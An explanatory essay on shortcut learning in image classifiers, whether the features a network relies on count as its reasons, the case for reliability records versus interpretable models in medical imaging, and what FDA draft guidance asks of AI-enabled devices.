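Better images can cause failures too. PatchCore looks for manufacturing defects by using a pretrained convolutional network to extract features from a product's image and comparing them with features from images of faultless products. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a resizing method that leaves fewer jagged edges, the F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.85, because PatchCore had relied partly on fine detail that the new method removed. Blurring the input images raised the score to 0.97 with the old resizing method and 0.96 with the new one.

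In CLIP, removing the units in an early layer that responded most to text raised accuracy on trucks with logos from 80.5% to 85.0%, without reducing accuracy on the original pictures. The advantage of repairing the shared network, rather than retraining a readout, is that the repair affects every classifier built on the network. But removing text detectors would harm a classifier that needs to read signs.

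### Large pretrained models and current remedies

Larger models and more data have not eliminated shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 124 spurious patterns from realistic tasks. Even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples helped the models with spurious patterns absent from those examples, which suggests they had learned something more general than a list of exceptions. However, their overall performance fell, much as average accuracy does after retraining a readout.

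Recent models also retain information that could serve as a shortcut. *Invisible Shortcuts*, a paper from August 2026, is about image encoders that "know your camera". The same kind of information identified the hospital in the pneumonia study. A readout can use it whenever one camera photographs more sick patients than another.

Several recent remedies leave most of the network unchanged. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) recommends whitening, which transforms activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that new readouts tend to rely more on features that account for much of the variance, so whitening could plausibly help. But it can't add a missing detector, and if the shortcut is the better predictor, it remains so after whitening.

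Other methods search for the shortcut first. Pahde et al. (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, used interpretability methods to find and reduce reliance on artefacts in two convolutional networks and in vision transformers, on four medical datasets. Some of the artefacts were planted and others occurred naturally, so the method is more useful than a test on planted artefacts alone would suggest. However, it can only correct shortcuts that somebody recognises.

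Developers can also check the data for shortcuts before they train a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect one kind of difference between positive and negative X-rays, such as sharpness or contrast. They found differences in both sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. If the networks find nothing, the data may still contain shortcuts of a kind they weren't built to detect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* warns that adding data does not necessarily reduce shortcut learning, and recommends more accurately annotated and less biased data. In the hospital example, adding X-rays would lower the marker's weight only if they came from places where the marker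 is less reliable.

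## Is a feature that causes a decision a reason for it, and does trust require reasons?

Someone who recognises a car can usually point to the wheels and say why they matter. Developers can use ablation and edited photographs to find out whether a network's answer "car" also depended on the wheels. But something can cause a conclusion without supporting it. A blow to the head, for example, might make someone believe that it is Tuesday.

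### Causes, motives and justifications

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason. A normative or justifying reason counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acts on. An explanatory reason explains why the action happened, whether or not it favoured the action. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Othello kills Desdemona because Iago has persuaded him that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, and his belief in it explains the killing. Nothing justifies the killing, since she is faithful and even infidelity would not justify murder.

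The same fact can both justify and motivate a decision, as when a finance minister taxes sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity. If she introduces the tax to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the decision may still be justified, but the justification isn't what moved her. Similarly, a network can correctly answer "wolf" because of the snow in a photograph, even when the photograph also contains ample evidence of a wolf.

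These examples concern actions, and naming what a photograph shows is more like forming a belief. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a good account of what it is to favour something should arguably cover beliefs too.

A decision can also have several explanations. Kasirzadeh (2019), in *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI*, imagines a job applicant, Nora, whom an algorithm rejects. Nora could ask which of her features caused the rejection or correlated with it. She could also ask about the statistical assumptions and optimisation goals, the role of the training data, and which of her quantifiable features contributed. Suppose the company defines a good employee as one who is likely to stay for a long time. Nora could learn that her short previous jobs caused the rejection and still not know whether that definition is a good one. Similarly, the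 network's answer for the wolf photograph can be explained by the snow in the picture or by the fact that 90 of the 100 wolves in the training set stood in snow, but only the second explains why the network came to rely on snow.

### The argument that features are reasons

The case for calling a feature the network's reason can be set out in four steps:

1. The decision depended on the feature.
2. The network represents the feature.
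3. The feature is evidence for the label.
4. So the feature was the network's reason for the decision.

Researchers can edit a photograph to test whether a network's answer depended on wheels or snow. They can also test whether it depended on a pattern that no person can see, because a tiny change to the image can reverse both the pattern and the answer.

Representation is harder to establish. A unit that responds to wheels and raises the scores of several kinds of vehicle is a good candidate for representing wheels. The snow unit may represent snow, wolves or white ground, depending on what determines a representation's content. If it represents wolves, the network's supposed reason for answering "wolf" only repeats the answer. The network also has an internal state that carries information about the invisible pattern, and it uses that information, which is roughly what Williams and colleagues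 require of a representation. The state could represent something even if people have no word for it.

A feature is evidence for a label if it is more common in images with that label than in the others, so the same feature can be evidence in one set of images and not in another. Its frequency in images with the label, divided by its frequency in the others, is the factor by which it multiplies the odds of the label. In the table, the figures for snow in the training photographs come from the earlier wolf example, and the rest are invented.

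| Feature and answer | Images | Frequency with the label | Frequency without it | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheels, "car" | Cars and boats, some on trailers | 60% | 3% | 20 |
| Wheels, "car" | Cars and lorries | 60% | 60% | 1 |
| Snow, "wolf" | Training photographs of wolves and huskies | 90% | 5% | 18 |
| Snow, "wolf" | Wolves and sled dogs at work | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| Invisible pattern, "cat" | Unaltered cats and dogs | 90% | 10% | 9 |
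| Invisible pattern, "cat" | Cats and dogs altered by an attacker | 10% | 90% | 1/9 |

Wheels are part of a car, so their connection with the label "car" is likely to hold in more places than snow's connection with "wolf". The argument can't separate wheels from snow by saying that only wheels are real evidence, because snow is good evidence for "wolf" in the training photographs and wheels are no evidence for "car" when the alternative is a lorry. An attacker can deliberately break the connection between an invisible pattern and its label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes printed glasses that led a face-recognition network to identify a man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time.

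Even if a decision depends on a feature that the network represents and that is evidence for the label, it doesn't quite follow that the feature is a reason for the decision. Someone might set a network's last weights at random and happen to connect its snow unit to "wolf" in a region where snow really is evidence of wolves. The answer would then depend on snow, but not because snow is evidence. People can be right by luck too, as when someone leaves for an appointment at five because a stopped clock happens to show the right time. Many philosophers deny that this person is guided by the fact that it is five, though others disagree. Training removes much of this luck, since it gives snow a positive weight because snow predicted the label. The argument is therefore stronger if it requires the decision to depend on the feature because the feature was evidence.

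Warren Quinn imagined someone who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing to be said for doing so. Such a person doesn't seem to act for a reason. A snow unit that raises the score for "wolf" seems rather like this disposition, since the network need not represent snow as counting in favour of that answer. Defenders of the view that a feature that causes a decision is a reason for it can reply that animals and young children seem to act for reasons without being able to judge that anything counts in favour of what they do. Some philosophers also deny that an agent must see its reasons as good ones.

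### Weighing, withdrawing and defending a reason

People weigh reasons for and against an action, such as that a joke is funny and that it will embarrass someone. A readout does something similar when it adds positive and negative evidence for a class. The weight of a human reason can also vary with context, and a network with ReLU units can imitate that. Suppose the evidence for "wolf" is ReLU(s − h), where s is 1 if there is snow and h is 1 if the animal wears a harness. Snow alone gives 1, but snow with a harness gives 0. Networks can therefore weigh evidence in a way that depends on context, so requiring that reasons be weighable would not exclude them.

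Withdrawing a reason is more demanding. Someone who learns that the clock has stopped no longer relies on it, even if no stopped clock has ever misled them before. An ordinary image classifier has fixed weights and takes only the image as input, so nobody can tell it that a sled-dog race is in town. A harness in the image helps only because its training images included harnesses. A developer can set the weight for snow to zero, but then the developer has withdrawn the reason, not the classifier.

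Having a reason shouldn't require being able to defend it in words. People recognise faces without being able to say how, and a dog may go to the door because it heard a key. Somebody must be able to defend a decision that harms a patient, but that can be a doctor or a developer rather than the network.

It is accurate to say that a fixed classifier relied on wheels, which are evidence for cars. Calling the wheels its reason is likely to mislead, because that suggests the network would disregard them if it learned they were painted on a wall. The feature can still be a reason for someone else. A doctor who sees that a classifier responded to a real sign of pneumonia can examine the sign and count it as evidence. If the classifier responded to a pattern that nobody can see, the doctor's only reason to accept the answer is that the classifier is usually right.

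### Buckner on invisible patterns

Buckner connects such patterns with a puzzle about induction from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t, or blue after it. Every emerald found so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two claims predict different colours after t. Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in their practices. Quine answered that evolution shaped people to notice properties that were useful to track, which gives them some justification for trusting their sense of similarity.

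That reassurance doesn't apply to patterns that people can't notice. But Quine also expected mature sciences to replace intuitive similarity with the properties in their most successful theories. Buckner argues that if networks predict better by using patterns that people can't grasp, followers of Quine should probably accept those patterns. The resulting explanations may then never give anyone a feeling of understanding.

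Buckner adds that some of these patterns may be artefacts, like lens flares, rather than properties of the objects. An artefact arises from the interaction between the world and the instrument or calculation used to study it. Another of Buckner's examples is the Gibbs phenomenon. When a sum of sine waves approximates a signal that jumps from −1 to 1, the curve overshoots to about 1.18 just after the jump. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. Someone who knows where the overshoot comes from can tell that it is a safe clue to when the signal jumped, but that reading the signal's height from it would give a value 18% too high.

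An X-ray classifier might predict pneumonia from a pattern that people cannot see. The pattern might come from diseased tissue or from the software that one hospital uses to compress its images, and in either case it would predict pneumonia equally well in new patients from the same hospitals. Developers who know that it comes from compression can predict that it will fail after a software update, and until then might use it to check which hospital an image came from. Buckner therefore calls for a systematic theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce.

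The fragile-features experiment doesn't show where the patterns come from. They proved useful on normal photographs, but that doesn't rule out artefacts, because artefacts can be predictive too, as the Gibbs overshoot predicts a jump. Two networks that process images in similar ways could also produce the same artefacts.

The boundary between artefacts and real patterns is also unclear. Someone measuring height has to treat the overshoot as an error, but it is a signal for someone measuring time, so calling it an artefact doesn't settle whether to use it. This weakens the classification but not Buckner's practical advice, because both users need to know when the pattern will persist.

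There is also evidence that people can at least partly perceive some adversarial patterns. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhou and Firestone in which people saw images made to fool networks and guessed which labels the networks had given them. They did better than chance on most of the images. However, guessing a network's label is easier than seeing the pattern that produced it.

A more basic objection is that safe use may not require understanding where a pattern comes from. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain.

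### Is a record of reliability enough?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend computational reliabilism. On this view, doctors are justified in believing a medical algorithm's results if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. For example, they may trust the chemotherapy dose an algorithm calculates even if they can't follow the calculation.

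Four indicators support the claim that an algorithm is reliable:

- verification, which compares its results with known solutions, and validation, which compares them with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an artefact of, for example, poor idealisation;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
- the judgment of experts.

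Their main argument against relying on transparency is that it leads to a regress. Suppose a second algorithm produces a heatmap or decision tree to explain the first. The user then needs a reason to believe that the second algorithm, which may be just as opaque, describes the first correctly. This concern is fair, since several saliency methods produced convincing maps even for networks with random weights. But researchers discovered that by testing the methods. If a good record can justify trust in an opaque classifier, it can also justify trust in an opaque explanation method, which ends the regress.

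Durán and Jongsma also seem to contradict themselves about transparency. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Their reply to critics, *Response to our reviewers* (2021), again presents their view as an alternative to transparency. They also say there that other indicators could be added to their list, such as estimates of how uncertain the algorithm is about a result.

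People who trust the same result can still disagree about how to act on it. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects an increased risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Suppose the risk is 20%. A doctor who considers a missed infection ten times as bad as unnecessary treatment would treat, because 0.2 × 10 = 2 is more than 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A doctor who considers it only twice as bad would wait, because 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 is less than 0.8. The algorithm's accuracy does not determine which doctor is right, so Durán and Jongsma want doctors and patients to discuss the options.

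Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this reasoning compelling but still see grounds for fear. They also discuss the gap between justified belief and justified action. In their reply, Durán and Jongsma agree that how much weight an algorithm should have in treatment decisions remains an open question.

The main limit of a classifier's record is that it may not hold when the images change. If a classifier reads 300 randomly chosen X-rays without an error, we can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a classifier with a 1% error rate would read all 300 correctly only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This calculation assumes that future X-rays come from the same source. In the hospital example, no number of extra tests at the training hospital would have predicted the classifier's failure where the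 marker was uninformative.

Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Robustness tests and a longer history of use can extend a system's record of reliability, but only to changes that somebody tested or that have already happened. This limit matters more for a network than it did for aspirin, because a hospital can replace its scanners overnight, while people's bodies changed little in seventy years.

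### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin holds that sensitive fields such as medicine should use interpretable algorithms instead of black boxes. The best argument for this is that an explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the model, whereas an interpretable model's own steps are the explanation. If a diagnosis visibly gives more weight to a hospital marker than to a sign of disease, a radiologist can notice a problem that a record of accurate diagnoses would not reveal, and object to the marker before another hospital uses the system.

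Durán and Jongsma reply that insisting on interpretable algorithms may defeat the purpose of using AI, which is to handle more data than people can. This reply is stronger the more accuracy an interpretable model loses on the task. Sometimes it may lose none, and sometimes the simpler model would miss more diagnoses. Interpretability is harder with images because the inputs are pixels. A short list of weighted findings is readable, but a network usually has to detect the findings first, and a concept score can carry information that its name doesn't suggest.

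When the images change, knowing the mechanism helps only someone who also knows what has changed. The table applies this to the hospital example.

| Change at the new hospital | What the visible weights allow | What they leave hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't use the marker, and the radiologist knows this | Setting the marker's weight to zero, which gives 80% accuracy | Nothing important |
| Staff put the marker on X-rays for an unrelated purpose, and nobody mentions it | Nothing, because the explanation looks as it did before | The marker no longer predicts disease |
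| A new scanner makes the sign detector fail | Noticing the failure, if someone compares the sign score with the X-ray | The failure, if people read only the score |

Accuracy tests at the new hospital would reveal the problem in the first two cases, but could miss it in the third as long as the marker remained reliable. An interpretable model therefore makes it easier to decide which checks to run, but doesn't replace them.

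### Should machines meet a stricter standard than people?

Zerilli and colleagues, as summarised by Durán and Jongsma, reject the idea that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect the neurons behind a radiologist's diagnosis, and hospitals accept the explanation the radiologist gives afterwards, which may be incomplete or mistaken. If such explanations are acceptable from people, demanding a full account of a network's inner workings is a double standard and could deprive patients of a more accurate diagnosis.

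Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already take responsibility for machines they don't fully understand, such as MRI scanners. The comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers do understand how a scanner works and can say under which conditions its images become unreliable. There may be no expert who understands a large network well enough to do the same.

There are also arguments for a stricter standard. One is that copies of a network make the same errors. If two radiologists each misread 10% of X-rays independently, both will misread the same one only 1% of the time, so a second opinion is valuable. Two copies of a network that misreads 10% will both misread the same 10%. Another is that networks are easier to examine, and it is reasonable to ask for evidence that takes little effort to obtain and prevents harm. Developers can rerun a network on a thousand edited versions of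 an X-ray, or remove a unit and compare the results, which nobody can do with a radiologist.

People can also adapt to change in ways that a fixed classifier can't. A radiologist who moves to another hospital and sees an unfamiliar marker can ask a colleague what it means, then stop relying on it. This doesn't show that people are always safer, since they also use shortcuts and recognise objects less well in scenes where those objects don't belong. But it does suggest that a network needs more testing after a move than a radiologist does, even if patients deserve equally good explanations from both. Critics who see a double standard therefore have a stronger case against demands for complete transparency than against demands for extra tests.

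Durán and Jongsma place some of the responsibility on doctors, who need not become programmers but should understand the input data and its quality, be able to judge whether an output is reasonable, and watch for a decline in their own skills. When a diagnosis is based on a pattern doctors cannot see, they can still check whether it fits the patient's other symptoms, but not whether the pattern was a good basis for it.

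### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that interprets scans. The FDA's nonbinding draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025) recommends what companies should submit to market a device that uses AI. Most of its recommendations on testing concern reliability under varied conditions, and it does not call for models that are interpretable by design.

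The FDA considers one site generally not enough to judge whether test data represent the intended patients, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that companies report results separately for subgroups, generally including sex, age, race, ethnicity, clinical site and equipment, such as the brand of camera. Separate results for each site would have exposed the problem in the pneumonia study, but they would not expose a shortcut that works at all the test sites.

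The FDA warns that a model may learn shortcuts, which are features peculiar to the study's data, especially if different groups of patients come from different sites. The agency notes that such errors are hard to find when people can't understand the variables a model uses. It mainly recommends better testing, with varied data that are independent of the training data and, where the risk warrants it, checks for foreseeable changes in the images or the conditions of use.

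The main evidence for software that helps doctors interpret images usually comes from reader studies, which compare doctors' performance with and without the software. These studies test the doctor and the software together, as they will be used with patients. A classifier that is accurate on its own may help little if doctors ignore its correct answers or follow its mistakes.

The FDA also asks for a description of the model, including its architecture, its features and the loss function used in training. But it uses "transparency" to mean giving users the design and performance information they need in a form they can understand and act on, which a company can do even if its network is opaque. The agency says such information can more than double people's willingness to use a device, but warns that disclosing a significant risk may not be enough to control it. Heatmaps and other explanation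 tools can "significantly mislead users" if they are badly designed, so companies should test them with the people who will use them.

Because a device's performance can decline after it goes on sale, the FDA encourages companies to monitor changes in patients, input data and user behaviour. It generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing one. It may require a plan for new types of device, and may make one a condition of approval for devices that need full premarket approval.

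The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), finalised that August, covers changes to AI software that a company plans in advance. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. The paper sets no requirements. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the January 2025 draft is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.
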